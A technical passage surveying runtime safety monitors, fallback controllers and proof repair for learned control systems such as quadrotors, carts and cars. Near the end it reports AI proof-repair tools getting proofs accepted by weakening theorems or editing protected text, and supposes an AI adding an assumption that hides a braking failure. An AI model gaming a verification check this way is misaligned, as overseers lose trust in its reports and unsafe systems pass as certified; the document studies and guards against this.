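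The method can be slow to detect a sudden change. Between updates, the settings of the Gaussian process stay fixed, including how quickly the disturbance may vary from one state to the next, so the standard deviation depends only on where the measurements were made. Surprising values shift the mean but don't widen the uncertainty, and old measurements from the same place limit that shift. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, so that older data count for less.

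### Checking one state or a whole surface

Confidence in the model can be high at the current state even when the system is heading for a region where the model is wrong. Fisac and colleagues therefore also define a global test. For any level between 0 and the current value of V, the system would have to cross the surface where V equals that level before becoming unsafe. If the true disturbance lies within the bound everywhere on one such surface, the safe controller can prevent the system from crossing it, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

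The global confidence is the probability that at least one such surface exists. If the safe controller takes over when this probability falls to a threshold, the designer gets a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ever. The global confidence has to be approximated because a surface has infinitely many points. Since the disturbances at neighbouring points are correlated, the approximation needs the joint probability that the bound holds at many sample points. The numerical methods that Fisac and colleagues cite could handle only about 25 points in total, such as five on each of five surfaces. They also propose a simpler lower bound that uses only the best single surface, which allows about 25 points for each surface but is still too slow for many onboard computers.

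Confidence over a whole surface can be much lower than confidence at any one point. If the disturbances at 25 points were independent and each had a 95 per cent chance of being within its bound, there would be only a 28 per cent chance that all 25 were within their bounds. Correlation between neighbouring points raises this figure.

The local test evaluates one short formula per step, but it guarantees little about the future. Suppose the disturbance is 0.18 inside its bound, the disturbance and the bound each vary by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between states, and the state moves by at most 2 units per second. The gap can then close at 2 per second, so the bound is guaranteed to hold for only another 0.09 seconds.

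### The quadrotor flights

Fisac and colleagues tried the method on quadrotors learning to follow a changing target height between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. The model had two state variables, height and vertical speed. In one flight, which did not use the confidence test, the learning controller started with its weights at zero and let the vehicle drop. The safe controller, which used a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², stopped the fall before the vehicle reached the floor. Within about a minute the vehicle was roughly following its target.

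A second flight started with the same bound but recomputed it from data. After 10 seconds, the system fitted a Gaussian process and computed a new safe set, which took about two seconds. The new set was too permissive. Soon after it took effect, the measured disturbances repeatedly approached the edge of the new bound, and the safe controller took over several times and kept the vehicle away from the ground. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first and smaller than the second. After that, low confidence caused no more interventions. The revision after 10 seconds had made the model worse, and the monitor protected the vehicle until there was enough data to correct it.

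In the third experiment, a lighter quadrotor used a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², and after about 45 seconds someone switched on a fan near the floor. The airflow created a vertical force that was missing from the model and grew stronger closer to the ground. Without the confidence test, the vehicle struck the ground repeatedly, although it still had its safe set and safe controller. With the test, it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

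The vehicle in these flights used only the local test, which does not guarantee that it will stay safe. The fan's effect increased gradually, which probably helped because the vehicle could measure a moderate disturbance before reaching a dangerous one. An abrupt change just above the floor would have left less time to react.

The flights also used a simplified formula that ignored how new data reduces uncertainty. In the numerical example, this keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 and gives a confidence of 0.64 instead of 0.73, so the safe controller takes over sooner. Once the mean moves outside the bound, the simplified formula overstates the confidence, but both formulas then give a confidence below one half.

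### False alarms and late alarms

The threshold determines how much evidence it takes to interrupt the system. With the ±0.98 bound and a posterior standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold of 0.9 triggers the safe controller when the estimated disturbance reaches 0.60, a threshold of 0.7 when it reaches 0.82, and a threshold of 0.5 when it reaches the bound itself. A threshold just under the initial probability of 0.95 would trigger the safe controller after minor deviations.

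A wider bound, such as a 99 per cent bound, makes alarms rarer but, like any wider family, shrinks the safe set, possibly until it is empty.

Fisac and colleagues' threshold does not directly limit how often false alarms occur. Cao and colleagues limit this by testing the certificate itself instead of the model. Their barrier B must not rise on average, and a monitor keeps a score of the evidence that it does. The score starts at 1, and after each step the monitor multiplies it by 1 plus a "bet" times the change in B. The monitor sets each bet from recent changes, before observing the next one. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Setting the alarm to go off at a score of 20 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent per run.

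This test can miss a steady rise in B. The bet can be at most 1/B to keep the score from becoming negative, so during a steady rise the score grows by at most the same factor as B. If B starts at 0.1, the score is at most 10 when B reaches 1, the lowest value an unsafe state can have. The system may therefore become unsafe before the score reaches 20. Fluctuations make detection easier because the bet is zero while the recent trend is downward, so the score keeps its gains from earlier rises.

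The designer can also vary the alarm level during a run. A patient setting starts the level at about 55 and lowers it to 20 by the end, which suits a drone that wobbles briefly after take-off. An impatient setting starts the level at about 7.4 and raises it to 20, which suits a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, but it increases the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 5 to 13.6 per cent.

Cao and colleagues measured false alarms in a simulated system with a valid certificate. They also ran a robot arm 180 times with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, and stopped it whenever the alarm went off. For the arm, they allowed a 10 per cent false-alarm probability at the standard setting. Without the stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 46.1 per cent of these runs.

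| Setting | False alarms from the worst starting state (%) | Faulty arm runs that left the workspace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 22.2 |
| Patient | 0.1 | 36.1 |

For the arm, the impatient setting was clearly the best of the three. It raised no alarms in runs without a fault, and stopping early sacrificed few successful runs, because the faulty arm completed its task in only 6.7 per cent of runs even without the stop. In some tasks, however, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm.

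An alarm can also correctly indicate that the certificate is invalid without preventing an accident. In another of Cao and colleagues' simulations, added noise invalidated a valid certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of a million runs, but the system never left its safe set, with or without the stop. As with a failed slack test, the proof no longer held but the system remained safe. If stopping is expensive, a designer may therefore want a setting that is slower to raise an alarm, or a response milder than a full stop.

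The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. Over many runs or revisions, the errors add up unless they share an error budget.

### Failures that leave no trace in the data

No choice of threshold helps if the measurements contain no information about the danger. Mootz and colleagues construct a system with two variables, but the controller and the monitor have access to only one. The hidden variable has no effect on the visible one, but it grows exponentially from any positive value and makes the system less safe. If it starts at exactly 0, the system stays safe forever. Suppose instead that it starts at 0.01, grows by a factor of e every second, and makes the system unsafe when it passes 1. The system then becomes unsafe after 4.6 seconds.

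The measurements are identical in both cases, so no monitor that relies on them can distinguish the cases. The model of the visible variable is exact, so the slack test passes with e = 0. Mootz and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they trained compressed representations of a cart balancing a pole. They could tell which representations gave a useful safety bound from how much the true level of safety varied among states that the representation could not distinguish, but not from the model error.

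A finite safety margin is enough to account for a hidden variable that decays on its own or has a limited effect on safety. If both the variable and its effect on safety can grow without limit, engineers have to measure the variable or something it affects.

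## What the system does while its certificate is being rechecked

A revision that puts a certificate in doubt does not always force the system to halt. The system can continue as before, keep to a smaller part of its safe set, hand over to a fallback controller, or stop. Each choice is safe only under a certain condition:

- The system may continue if the old proof still applies. The revised model may belong to the certified family or pass the slack test, or the proof may still hold at every state the system can reach before the recheck ends.
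- It may contract to a smaller safe set if the old model is still right on the boundary of that set.
- It may hand over to a fallback controller if the fallback is safe from the current state and the revision has not undermined the proof of this.
- It may stop if it can come to a halt safely and can safely stay there for as long as the recheck lasts.

Stopping is an action like any other, so it also needs a safety proof. A cart standing in front of a wall is safe for ever, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup controller in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, as a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. An insulin pump can stop for a while, but eventually the patient's blood sugar rises dangerously. If the pump continues with too high a dose, blood sugar may fall dangerously low.

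### How much reserve a wait requires

Suppose the cart is 11 metres from the wall, moving at 10 m/s. Its certificate for b = 5 requires 10 metres, so the cart is inside its safe set. Then a revision lowers b to 4. Even immediate braking now takes 12.5 metres, and the cart hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. A faster recheck or a better fallback controller would make no difference, because no response that starts after the revision can guarantee safety.

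The cart therefore needs a reserve of distance before the revision arrives. To calculate it, engineers choose a pessimistic braking rate b′ that covers the revisions they want the cart to survive. If the cart cruises at speed v for T seconds and then brakes at b′, it stops in time if

d ≥ vT + v²/(2b′).

For a 2-second recheck at 10 m/s with b′ = 4, the cart needs 32.5 metres, of which 20 are for cruising and 12.5 for braking. T has to include any delay before the brakes take effect. Pek and Althoff use a rule of the same form for cars in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. With their 0.3-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², a car moving at 10 m/s has to keep 15.5 metres from a stationary obstacle.

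The cart needs only the 12.5 metres of braking distance to stay safe. The other 20 metres give the recheck time to finish before the fallback has to intervene. With 15 metres in total, the cart can wait for a quarter of a second and must then brake, whether or not the recheck has finished. With 11 metres, it could cruise through a 2-second recheck only at 4.3 m/s or less.

The distance also depends on what the cart does while it waits:

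| Behaviour during a 2-second recheck | Distance needed from 10 m/s with b′ = 4 (m) |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 40.0 |
| Cruise | 32.5 |
| Slow down at 2 m/s² | 20.5 |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 12.5 |

A similar rule applies to other systems. Let C be a barrier function for the fallback controller in the pessimistic model, which means the fallback is safe from every state with C ≤ 0. If C can rise by at most r per second during the wait, the system can wait T seconds from any state with C ≤ −rT. For the cart, C = v²/(2b′) − d rises by v per second at constant speed, which gives the formula above.

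A system moving at 10 m/s travels another 10 metres for every extra second of rechecking, so a three-minute recheck would require about 1.8 kilometres of reserve. For a long recheck, the system needs a way to wait without using up its reserve.

### Contracting to an inner level

One way for the system to contract its safe set uses the safety value V of Fisac and colleagues, which is the margin to the constraints that the controller can guarantee from each state. The system picks a level α above zero and keeps V at α or higher.

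The smaller set is also a safe set. At a state with V = α, the controller can guarantee a margin of α against the worst disturbance. If even the best action let V fall, the guaranteed margin would be smaller than α. The controller can therefore keep V from falling below α for as long as the recheck takes. As in the global confidence test, the disturbance bound needs to be correct only on the surface where V = α.

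*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that not every smaller set has this property. Suppose the cart must stay in its safe set and also at least 15 metres from the wall. When it is exactly 15 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s, it satisfies both conditions, but it will immediately violate the second even under full braking.

The inner levels of a barrier certificate may not contain the system either. Unless λ = 1, B can rise towards zero, for example from −1 to −0.9 in one step with λ = 0.9, and the system can then leave the level where it was supposed to wait.

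*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated quadcopters that shrink their safe set while they compute a new one. The first quadcopter moved only up and down, following a target height between 0.35 and 2.3 metres. Its initial model allowed for disturbances of up to 0.3 m/s². Then a simulated fan on the floor added a vertical acceleration that averaged 3 m/s² at the lowest permitted height and weakened with height.

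When the quadcopter measured a disturbance outside its bound, it contracted its safe set and stayed in the smaller region. There it collected data, fitted a new disturbance model and computed a new safe set. Computing the set took 0.71 seconds, and most of the wait was spent collecting data and fitting the model. The new model showed that the wind was pushing the quadcopter away from the floor, so it could go back down. The contraction had been unnecessary, but there was no way to tell beforehand. Measurement noise also occasionally caused contractions before there was any wind.

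The second quadcopter had ten state variables and flew a figure of eight through a room with wind in one corner. It also kept to an inner level, for an average of 3.3 minutes, and then resumed its course with a safe set that accounted for the wind.

Contraction suits errors like these, which are large in one region and small elsewhere, better than errors that are present everywhere. For the cart with b = 5, V is d − v²/10. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², V falls during full braking from any speed, so no inner level above zero is a safe set for a moving cart. From 10 m/s, V falls by 2.5 metres before the cart stops. A cart that started with V at 2.5 metres or more would still stop in time, but only because its reserve covered that fall.

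### Handing over to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture is a common way to hand over control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers during operation. A high-performance controller without a safety guarantee does the normal work, a fallback controller stands by, and a decision module chooses between them.

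The decision module needs the set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set of acceptable states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. A common technique shrinks this set by a margin, based on how fast the state can change and the length of one time step, and switches to the fallback when the state leaves the smaller set. This is the reserve rule with T equal to one time step. For the cruising cart with b′ = 4 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the margin is 1 metre, so the fallback takes over at 13.5 metres. To keep the main controller in charge throughout a recheck, engineers have to set T to the length of the recheck.

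As with a safety filter, engineers should be able to replace the main controller without repeating the safety argument, but they would have to repeat it after revising the world model. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions even for replacing the controller. If engineers can only approximate the set of recoverable states, they have to underestimate it, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary.

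*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces an advance proof of the fallback with runtime checks of its behaviour. In one case study, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers occasionally output unsafe commands. Runtime checks could help after a model revision because there is no old proof of the fallback to repair. But the checks depend on predicting what the aircraft will do, so they still need an accurate model.

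### Fail-safe trajectories

In traffic, the recoverable states depend on every nearby road user, so nobody can compute them all in advance. Pek and Althoff instead give the car one verified emergency plan at a time. Each time the car's planner proposes a trajectory, their method does the following:

1. Predict all the positions that other road users could occupy if they obey the traffic rules.
2. Find the last point on the proposed trajectory from which a collision-free way out is guaranteed to exist.
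3. Plan a fail-safe trajectory from that point to a state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a dedicated area.
4. Approve the proposed trajectory up to that point, followed by the fail-safe trajectory, if all these calculations succeed.

The safety argument is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. While it carries out one approved plan, it tries to get approval for the next. If this succeeds, it switches to the new plan. If not, it continues with the old one, which ends with a fail-safe trajectory. The car therefore always has an approved plan that ends safely.

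With this approach, safety during a recheck does not depend on when the new calculation finishes. If the calculation is late, the car carries out a manoeuvre it has already verified.

The guarantee covers accidents that the car would cause. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call this legal safety because it assumes that other road users obey the traffic rules.

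Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW test car, which remained safe in all of them. In one, they deliberately used a planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. It drove the BMW towards a foam car at about 10 m/s without reacting, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in each of the three experiments they describe in detail.

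Pek and Althoff also measured how often the method would interrupt normal driving, using recordings of a human driver in afternoon traffic near Munich. On the drive with the most interruptions, the method could not verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64 per cent. They examined each case and judged 47 interruptions justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 were unnecessary, 33 of them because the world model did not include right-of-way rules. The longest unnecessary interruption would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

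Gentler emergency braking is more comfortable but causes more interruptions, because the plan has to cover a longer period. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

### Checking the certificate just ahead of the system

When the certificate is a neural network, a full recheck may take hours because it has to cover every state. But the system can continue safely for a few seconds as long as the proof holds at the states it could reach in that time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check these states while the system is running. They developed the method for certificates that take too much computation to verify in full, but it could also be used during a recheck if it used the revised model.

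At each observation, a monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. The monitor needs the limits on the control inputs for this, but not the policy. A verifier then tests the certificate's conditions in that region. If they hold, the system continues; otherwise, the fallback takes over before the system leaves the part of the state space where the certificate is valid.

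The monitor has to look far enough ahead to leave time for the fallback. Suppose it observes the system every ε seconds, each check takes less than ε seconds, and the fallback needs h seconds. If a check starts now, the system relies on its result until the next check finishes, up to 2ε seconds from now. The fallback may then need another h seconds, so the region must cover the next 2ε + h seconds. For a cart that takes 2.5 seconds to stop, with a check every 0.1 seconds, this is 2.7 seconds.

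Henzinger and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. The approaching satellite had to stay within a permitted region, and its controller acted every 0.1 seconds. To save time, the monitor first searched the predicted region for unsafe states and checked the certificate near the boundary where B = 0 only if it found one. The network is linear on each of many small pieces of the state space, so the test on each piece reduces to a set of linear inequalities.

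A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead, whereas full verification of one of the networks had not finished after two hours. The monitor found violations in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A certificate that is invalid somewhere may therefore still be good enough for a short stretch of most runs. Looking further ahead gives earlier warning but also interrupts more runs that might have ended safely.

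The check cannot add to the system's reserve, so if the system is already close to the edge of the certified region when the violation is detected, the fallback may come too late, as it would for the cart at 11 metres. The predicted region also depends on the model's accuracy. If the monitor still predicts where the cart can go using the old brake model, it may leave out states the cart could reach.

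### When the fallback depends on the same faulty model

A fallback provides no protection if the error that invalidated the main certificate also invalidates the fallback's certificate. If engineers assumed b = 5 when they proved that the cart can stop from 10 metres away, that proof fails along with the main one when the brakes weaken. The same problem occurred in Fisac and colleagues' fan experiment, where the quadrotor hit the ground although its safe controller was available.

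*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model and its uncertainty to decide when to switch to a backup policy, but takes that policy and its safe set as given. Shared software can also be a weakness. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, so an operating-system fault that crashes the fallback or the decision module can still cause an accident.

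The simplest remedy is to prove the fallback safe for a wider family of models than the main certificate covers. This is usually easier than widening the main certificate because the fallback is simpler than the main policy. For example, the cart's main certificate could assume b = 5 while its fallback assumes only that b is at least 4. The drawback is that the wider family requires extra distance, which also limits the main policy.

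Another remedy is a fallback that adapts to the error. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes L1-Simplex, whose fallback estimates linear errors in the model and compensates for them, and RSimplex, which can also handle nonlinear ones. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) describes a fallback for self-driving cars that learns a new vehicle model when the car leaves its safety envelope or the measured uncertainty passes a threshold. But these fallbacks can compensate for an error only within the system's physical limits. If the brakes cannot deliver more than 4 m/s², the cart cannot stop in 11 metres, however accurately the controller estimates b.

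A fallback could also rely on different equipment, such as an emergency brake that grips the rail on a rail cart. A revision to the model of the wheel brakes would not affect it. Rain might weaken both brakes, so engineers still need to check which assumptions the two proofs share. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for joint checks of detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery whenever the policy, the monitor or the backup controller changes. It adds that the guarantee still does not cover an abrupt change beyond the assumed disturbance bounds.

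### Returning control

In traditional Simplex, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). This is easy to justify, but one false alarm ends the task. Phan and colleagues add a way to return control to the neural controller, which they retrain after it proposes a potentially unsafe action. Their case studies include a rover in an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas.

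After a revision, the main policy can take back control only if the recheck succeeds and the current state is in the new safe set. At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, the cart satisfies the old rule for b = 5 but not the new one for b = 4, so the main policy must not take over there. Yu notes that switching to a controller that stores information from earlier steps can fail if the controller resumes from a different internal state than the one used in the safety check. As part of the release, engineers must also install the new version without disturbing the system.

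Some methods return control to the learning controller before anyone has revised the model. In Fisac and colleagues' method, this can happen as soon as confidence in the old model recovers. But confidence may recover only because the vehicle has moved away from the region where the model is wrong. In the fan experiment, the target height later led the quadrotor back towards the disturbed air, and the safe controller had to intervene again. By contrast, the monitor in Henzinger and colleagues' algorithm never withdraws a warning once it has found a possible violation.

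Control can also switch back and forth rapidly. In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, this happened for several seconds near the edge of the safe set. The learning controller had control only briefly each time, so it learned little about the effects of its own commands. Switching alone does not make the system unsafe if every takeover happens at a recoverable state, but the reserve has to cover any takeover delay.

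To reduce this switching, engineers can set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the main controller gets control back only when the system is both safe and stable. For the cart, engineers could require 2 metres of reserve beyond the point where the fallback takes over. At a constant 5 m/s, the main policy would then keep control for at least 0.4 seconds.

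The system also has to record correctly what happens while the fallback is in control, because the next revision may use these data. Yu distinguishes the action the policy proposed from the action the system carried out. Suppose the cart's policy proposes to coast, but the fallback brakes at 4 m/s². If the log pairs the loss of speed with the proposal to coast, the revised model will predict that a coasting cart slows down at 4 m/s², and a policy that relies on this prediction will brake too late.

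If the recheck fails, the system has to remain safe until someone repairs the certificate. A stopped cart can wait indefinitely, but a hovering drone will run out of power. The drone's fallback therefore needs a time limit for hovering and a verified way to land on the remaining charge.

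## Repairing a logical proof after the model's equations change

While a fallback controller keeps the system safe, engineers can repair its safety certificate. If the certificate is a logical proof about differential equations and control code, they have to change the equations, the code and the proof together, because the code depends on the equations and the proof depends on both.

### The formula and its proof script

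Fulton and Platzer state their safety claims in differential dynamic logic, the language of the theorem prover KeYmaera X. A claim has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

Here ctrl is the control code and plant is the set of differential equations. The semicolon means that one runs after the other, the star means that the pair repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that a system starting in a state that satisfies init stays safe, however often the controller acts and whatever the environment does that the equations allow.

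For the cart, safe is the condition d ≥ 0, and init is the condition d ≥ v²/(2b) with b > 0. The control code either brakes fully or, if there is enough room, accelerates. The equations are d′ = −v and v′ = a, where the prime means rate of change and a is the acceleration the controller chose. They apply for at most T seconds, until the controller acts again, and only while the cart is not rolling backwards.

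The proof is a script, a short program of proof steps that the prover carries out. Fulton and Platzer's script for a braking car moves the initial condition into the assumptions, supplies a loop invariant, and leaves the remaining goals to the prover's automation. The loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start of every control cycle, is that the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/(2b). The automation must then prove that the initial condition implies the invariant, that one cycle preserves it, and that it implies safety.

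### Five ways to update a model and its proof

A verification-preserving model update takes a formula and a script that proves it, and returns a new formula and a script that proves the new one. Fulton and Platzer describe five:

- One update replaces a symbol such as b with a measured value. It detects which variables are parameters and uses the initial conditions to limit the values it may insert.
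- Another replaces a worst-case bound with a closer approximation from a series expansion, and adds proof steps showing that the approximation really is a bound.
- A disturbance update adds an unknown term to the equations and adjusts the controller's tests and the proof to match.
- An obstacle that stood still can get equations of motion. If it moves in a circle, the controller has to keep clear of the whole circle, and the new script proves that the obstacle stays on it.
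- The last update needs no earlier model. From recorded runs and a safety condition, it computes linear equations, a controller, initial conditions and a proof script.

The published equations for the circling obstacle, x′ = −y and y′ = −x, seem to contain a sign error, because they describe a hyperbola. A circle needs y′ = x. KeYmaera X would reject a proof that the obstacle stays on a circle under the published equations, so computing the proof along with the model would expose the error.

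The formal definition of an update requires only that the new script proves the new formula. An update that returned "1 = 1" with a one-line proof would satisfy it, although Fulton and Platzer clearly intend the update to preserve the safety property. Engineers therefore have to check that the new formula describes the revised world model and keeps the old safety condition.

### Two repairs of the cart's proof

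Suppose the cart's proof keeps b as a symbol and assumes only that it is positive. New brake tests guarantee at least 4 m/s², so the engineers replace b with 4 throughout the formula and the script. The required distance becomes v²/8. The controller's test for accelerating at A m/s² for T seconds is

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b),

and it changes too, from 11.2 to 13.8 metres in the earlier example with v = 10, A = 1 and T = 0.1. The proof already covers every positive b, so the only thing left to check is that 4 is positive. But the inserted value has to be a lower bound. If 4 is the average of the tests and the brakes sometimes deliver 3.8, the new formula has a valid proof but does not describe the cart.

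Now suppose that b = 5 is still right, but data show that slopes and wind change the cart's acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The equation v′ = a becomes v′ = a + w, where w can be anything from −1 to 1. At worst, full braking slows the cart at only 4 m/s², so the required distance rises from v²/10 to v²/8.

The old invariant says that the reserve d − v²/10 is never negative. In the old model, full braking keeps this reserve constant. With the disturbance, v′ is −5 + w, and the reserve changes at the rate

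−v − (v/5)(−5 + w) = −wv/5.

This is negative whenever w is positive and the cart is moving, so the old proof fails at this step. The new reserve, d − v²/8, changes at the rate

−v − (v/4)(−5 + w) = (1 − w)v/4,

which is never negative because w is at most 1. Braking therefore preserves the new invariant.

The controller's test needs another change because the disturbance can also add to the cart's acceleration. The speed may rise by 0.2 m/s instead of 0.1 in a tenth of a second, so the test has to require 14.0 metres. If the engineers changed only the braking rate in the test, from 5 to 4, it would require 13.8 metres, and the prover could not show that accelerating preserves the invariant. With the right test, the new script can have the same three steps as the old one, with v²/8 in the invariant. The initial condition also changes to d ≥ v²/8.

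Fulton and Platzer consider such updates easiest at design time because generating new models and proofs takes a lot of computation. Designers can prepare verified models for the deviations they expect, so that the system only has to choose among them during operation. For their cruise-control simulation, for example, Fulton and Platzer combined the disturbance and parameter updates. If the data reveal a deviation that nobody prepared for, engineers have to revise the proof.

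### Rechecking only what depends on the change

A long proof consists of many smaller statements, and a revision may affect only some of them. The cart's proof could have this structure:

| Statement | Recheck if the brakes change | Recheck if the motor changes |
|---|---|---|
| The controller may always brake | No | No |
| The cart covers at most a certain distance while accelerating | No | Yes |
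| Braking preserves the invariant | Yes | No |
| Accelerating after a passed test preserves the invariant | Yes | Yes |
| The cart never hits the wall | Yes | Yes |

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, keep track of this with a dependency graph. Its nodes are definitions, assumptions, statements and checked proofs, and its links show which nodes use which others. After a change, their checker rechecks the changed nodes and everything that depends on them, directly or indirectly, and keeps the rest. They prove that every theorem it keeps or newly accepts is valid under the revised assumptions, provided that:

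- the graph has no cycles, so no statement helps to justify itself;
- the graph records every dependency;
- the checker rechecks every affected statement in its revised form and context;
- the checker accepts a statement only after accepting all its premises.

A missing link is dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. Suppose someone links the cart's braking statement to the value of b but not to the equation v′ = a. When the engineers add the disturbance, b stays at 5, so the checker keeps the statement even though it is now false.

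Software can find many of these links automatically. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for Lean, a proof assistant used in mathematics and software verification. The tool computes a fingerprint of each statement and all the definitions it relies on, after Lean has expanded the notation. If someone changes the definition of stopping distance, the fingerprint of every theorem that uses it changes, even if the theorem's own text does not.

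Ding and Shang tested reuse on the design of AI infrastructure, the chips and software that run AI models. They refined a matrix multiplication in five steps, from the mathematical operation down to memory banks and queues. After the fifth step, a full check took 92 solver queries and 0.96 seconds. Reuse cut this to 27 queries and 0.38 seconds.

The saving was smaller when an AI agent edited an existing program. Keeping unchanged nodes cut the time by only about 2 per cent, because the edits invalidated a large node. Reusing identical solver queries inside that node made checking 1.25 times faster. Revising a world model is probably closer to this case, since most of a safety proof depends on the equations. Ding and Shang's proofs covered small, bounded models of a chip's schedule, without differential equations, so the figures are only a rough guide for carts and drones.

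### How proofs break, and how repairs go wrong

Programmers have a similar problem when they change a program that already has a proof. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (Mandiga and Li, 2026) summarises several earlier repair tools. PUMPKIN PATCH learns a repair from related changes to other proofs, PUMPKIN Pi carries proofs over when one data type replaces an equivalent one, and Baldur uses a language model to rewrite a whole proof in response to error messages.

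Mandiga and Li measured how often proofs survive without repair. They made 458 rewrites of small Lean programs and proved that each one computes the same results as the original. When they moved part of a program into a helper function, on average only 4.3 per cent of the benchmark's own proofs still worked, as did 13 to 27 per cent of the proofs from three specialised AI provers. Changing a single identifier repaired 109 of the 139 broken proofs on which they tried it. So a proof can break even when the theorem is still true and the repair is trivial. Weaker brakes are a harder case, because they change what the cart can do and the repair has to change the controller too.

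AI agents now attempt such larger repairs. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex repaired the proofs for a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory, after the collector's code and specification changed. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), an agent updates a compiler's correctness proofs when it changes the code they cover.

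An agent can also get a proof accepted by weakening the theorem. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) describe a case of this in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, which concerns a controller for two connected water tanks. They used ChatGPT to look for proofs and eventually had a version that the proof assistant Isabelle accepted in full, but 16 of the 100 original declarations had changed materially. Some changes were useful, such as supplying a missing definition. But the main theorem now assumed three of the four requirements it was supposed to prove, and the safety limit had changed from "below capacity" to "at or below capacity".

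The same could happen to the cart. An AI asked to repair the proof after the disturbance w appears could add the assumption that w is never positive. The old reserve, which changes at the rate −wv/5, then never falls during braking. The old braking proof works again, but only because the new assumption excludes every slope and gust that weakens the braking.

A separate check on the AI's edits can catch repairs that alter protected text. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) counts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and another program confirms that the AI changed nothing outside the permitted parts. Isabelle accepted 144 final candidates from 180 runs, and six of them had altered protected text. When the AI could edit only the body of the proof, it produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs with no violations. When it could edit the whole file, it produced 31 in 36.

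After a model revision, the AI needs wider permission to make edits because the equations, the initial condition and the controller's test may all have to change. Engineers can still prevent it from editing the safety condition and the bounds on w.

### Whether automated provers make reuse unnecessary

Engineers would have little need to save an old proof if an AI could quickly write a new one after every revision. AI-written proofs already cost little. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), two AI models proved 1,325 theorems about programs for 643 dollars, or 48 cents each. Hard problems cost more. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), the most expensive proofs cost about 13 dollars with the paper's own system and about 30 with a general coding agent. *RAIN* (2026) reports success rates above 90 per cent on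 several software-verification benchmarks.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the cart's proof in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and gave it five theorems about controlled physical systems that KeYmaera X could not prove with its own automation. GPT-5 proved all five. They ran two sets of four parallel attempts for each theorem, and each set cost 2 to 12 dollars and took 17 to 93 minutes. For one theorem, about cooling a nuclear power plant, the two sets took 47 and 40 minutes, compared with three days for a human expert.

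These times are far too long for a system in operation. At 10 m/s, the cart would travel 10 kilometres in 17 minutes and 56 kilometres in 93. Newer models may be faster, but *MAGS* (2026) used later models to translate the outputs of AI agents into formal claims and prove them, and this still took 68 minutes on average for robotics tasks. By contrast, inserting a new braking rate into a symbolic proof only requires checking that the rate meets the proof's conditions.

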